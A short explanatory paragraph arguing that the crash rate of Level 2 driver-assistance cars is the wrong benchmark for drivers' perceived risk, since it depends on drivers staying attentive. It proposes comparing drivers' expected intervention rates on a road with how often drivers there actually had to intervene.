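The crash rate of Level 2 cars reflects the car and an attentive driver together, so it is the wrong record for checking drivers' perceived risk. A driver who correctly believes that crashes are rare may conclude that she can stop watching the road, even though drivers' attention helps keep crashes rare. A better test would be to ask drivers how often they expect to have to intervene on a particular road, and compare their answers with how often drivers there actually had to.
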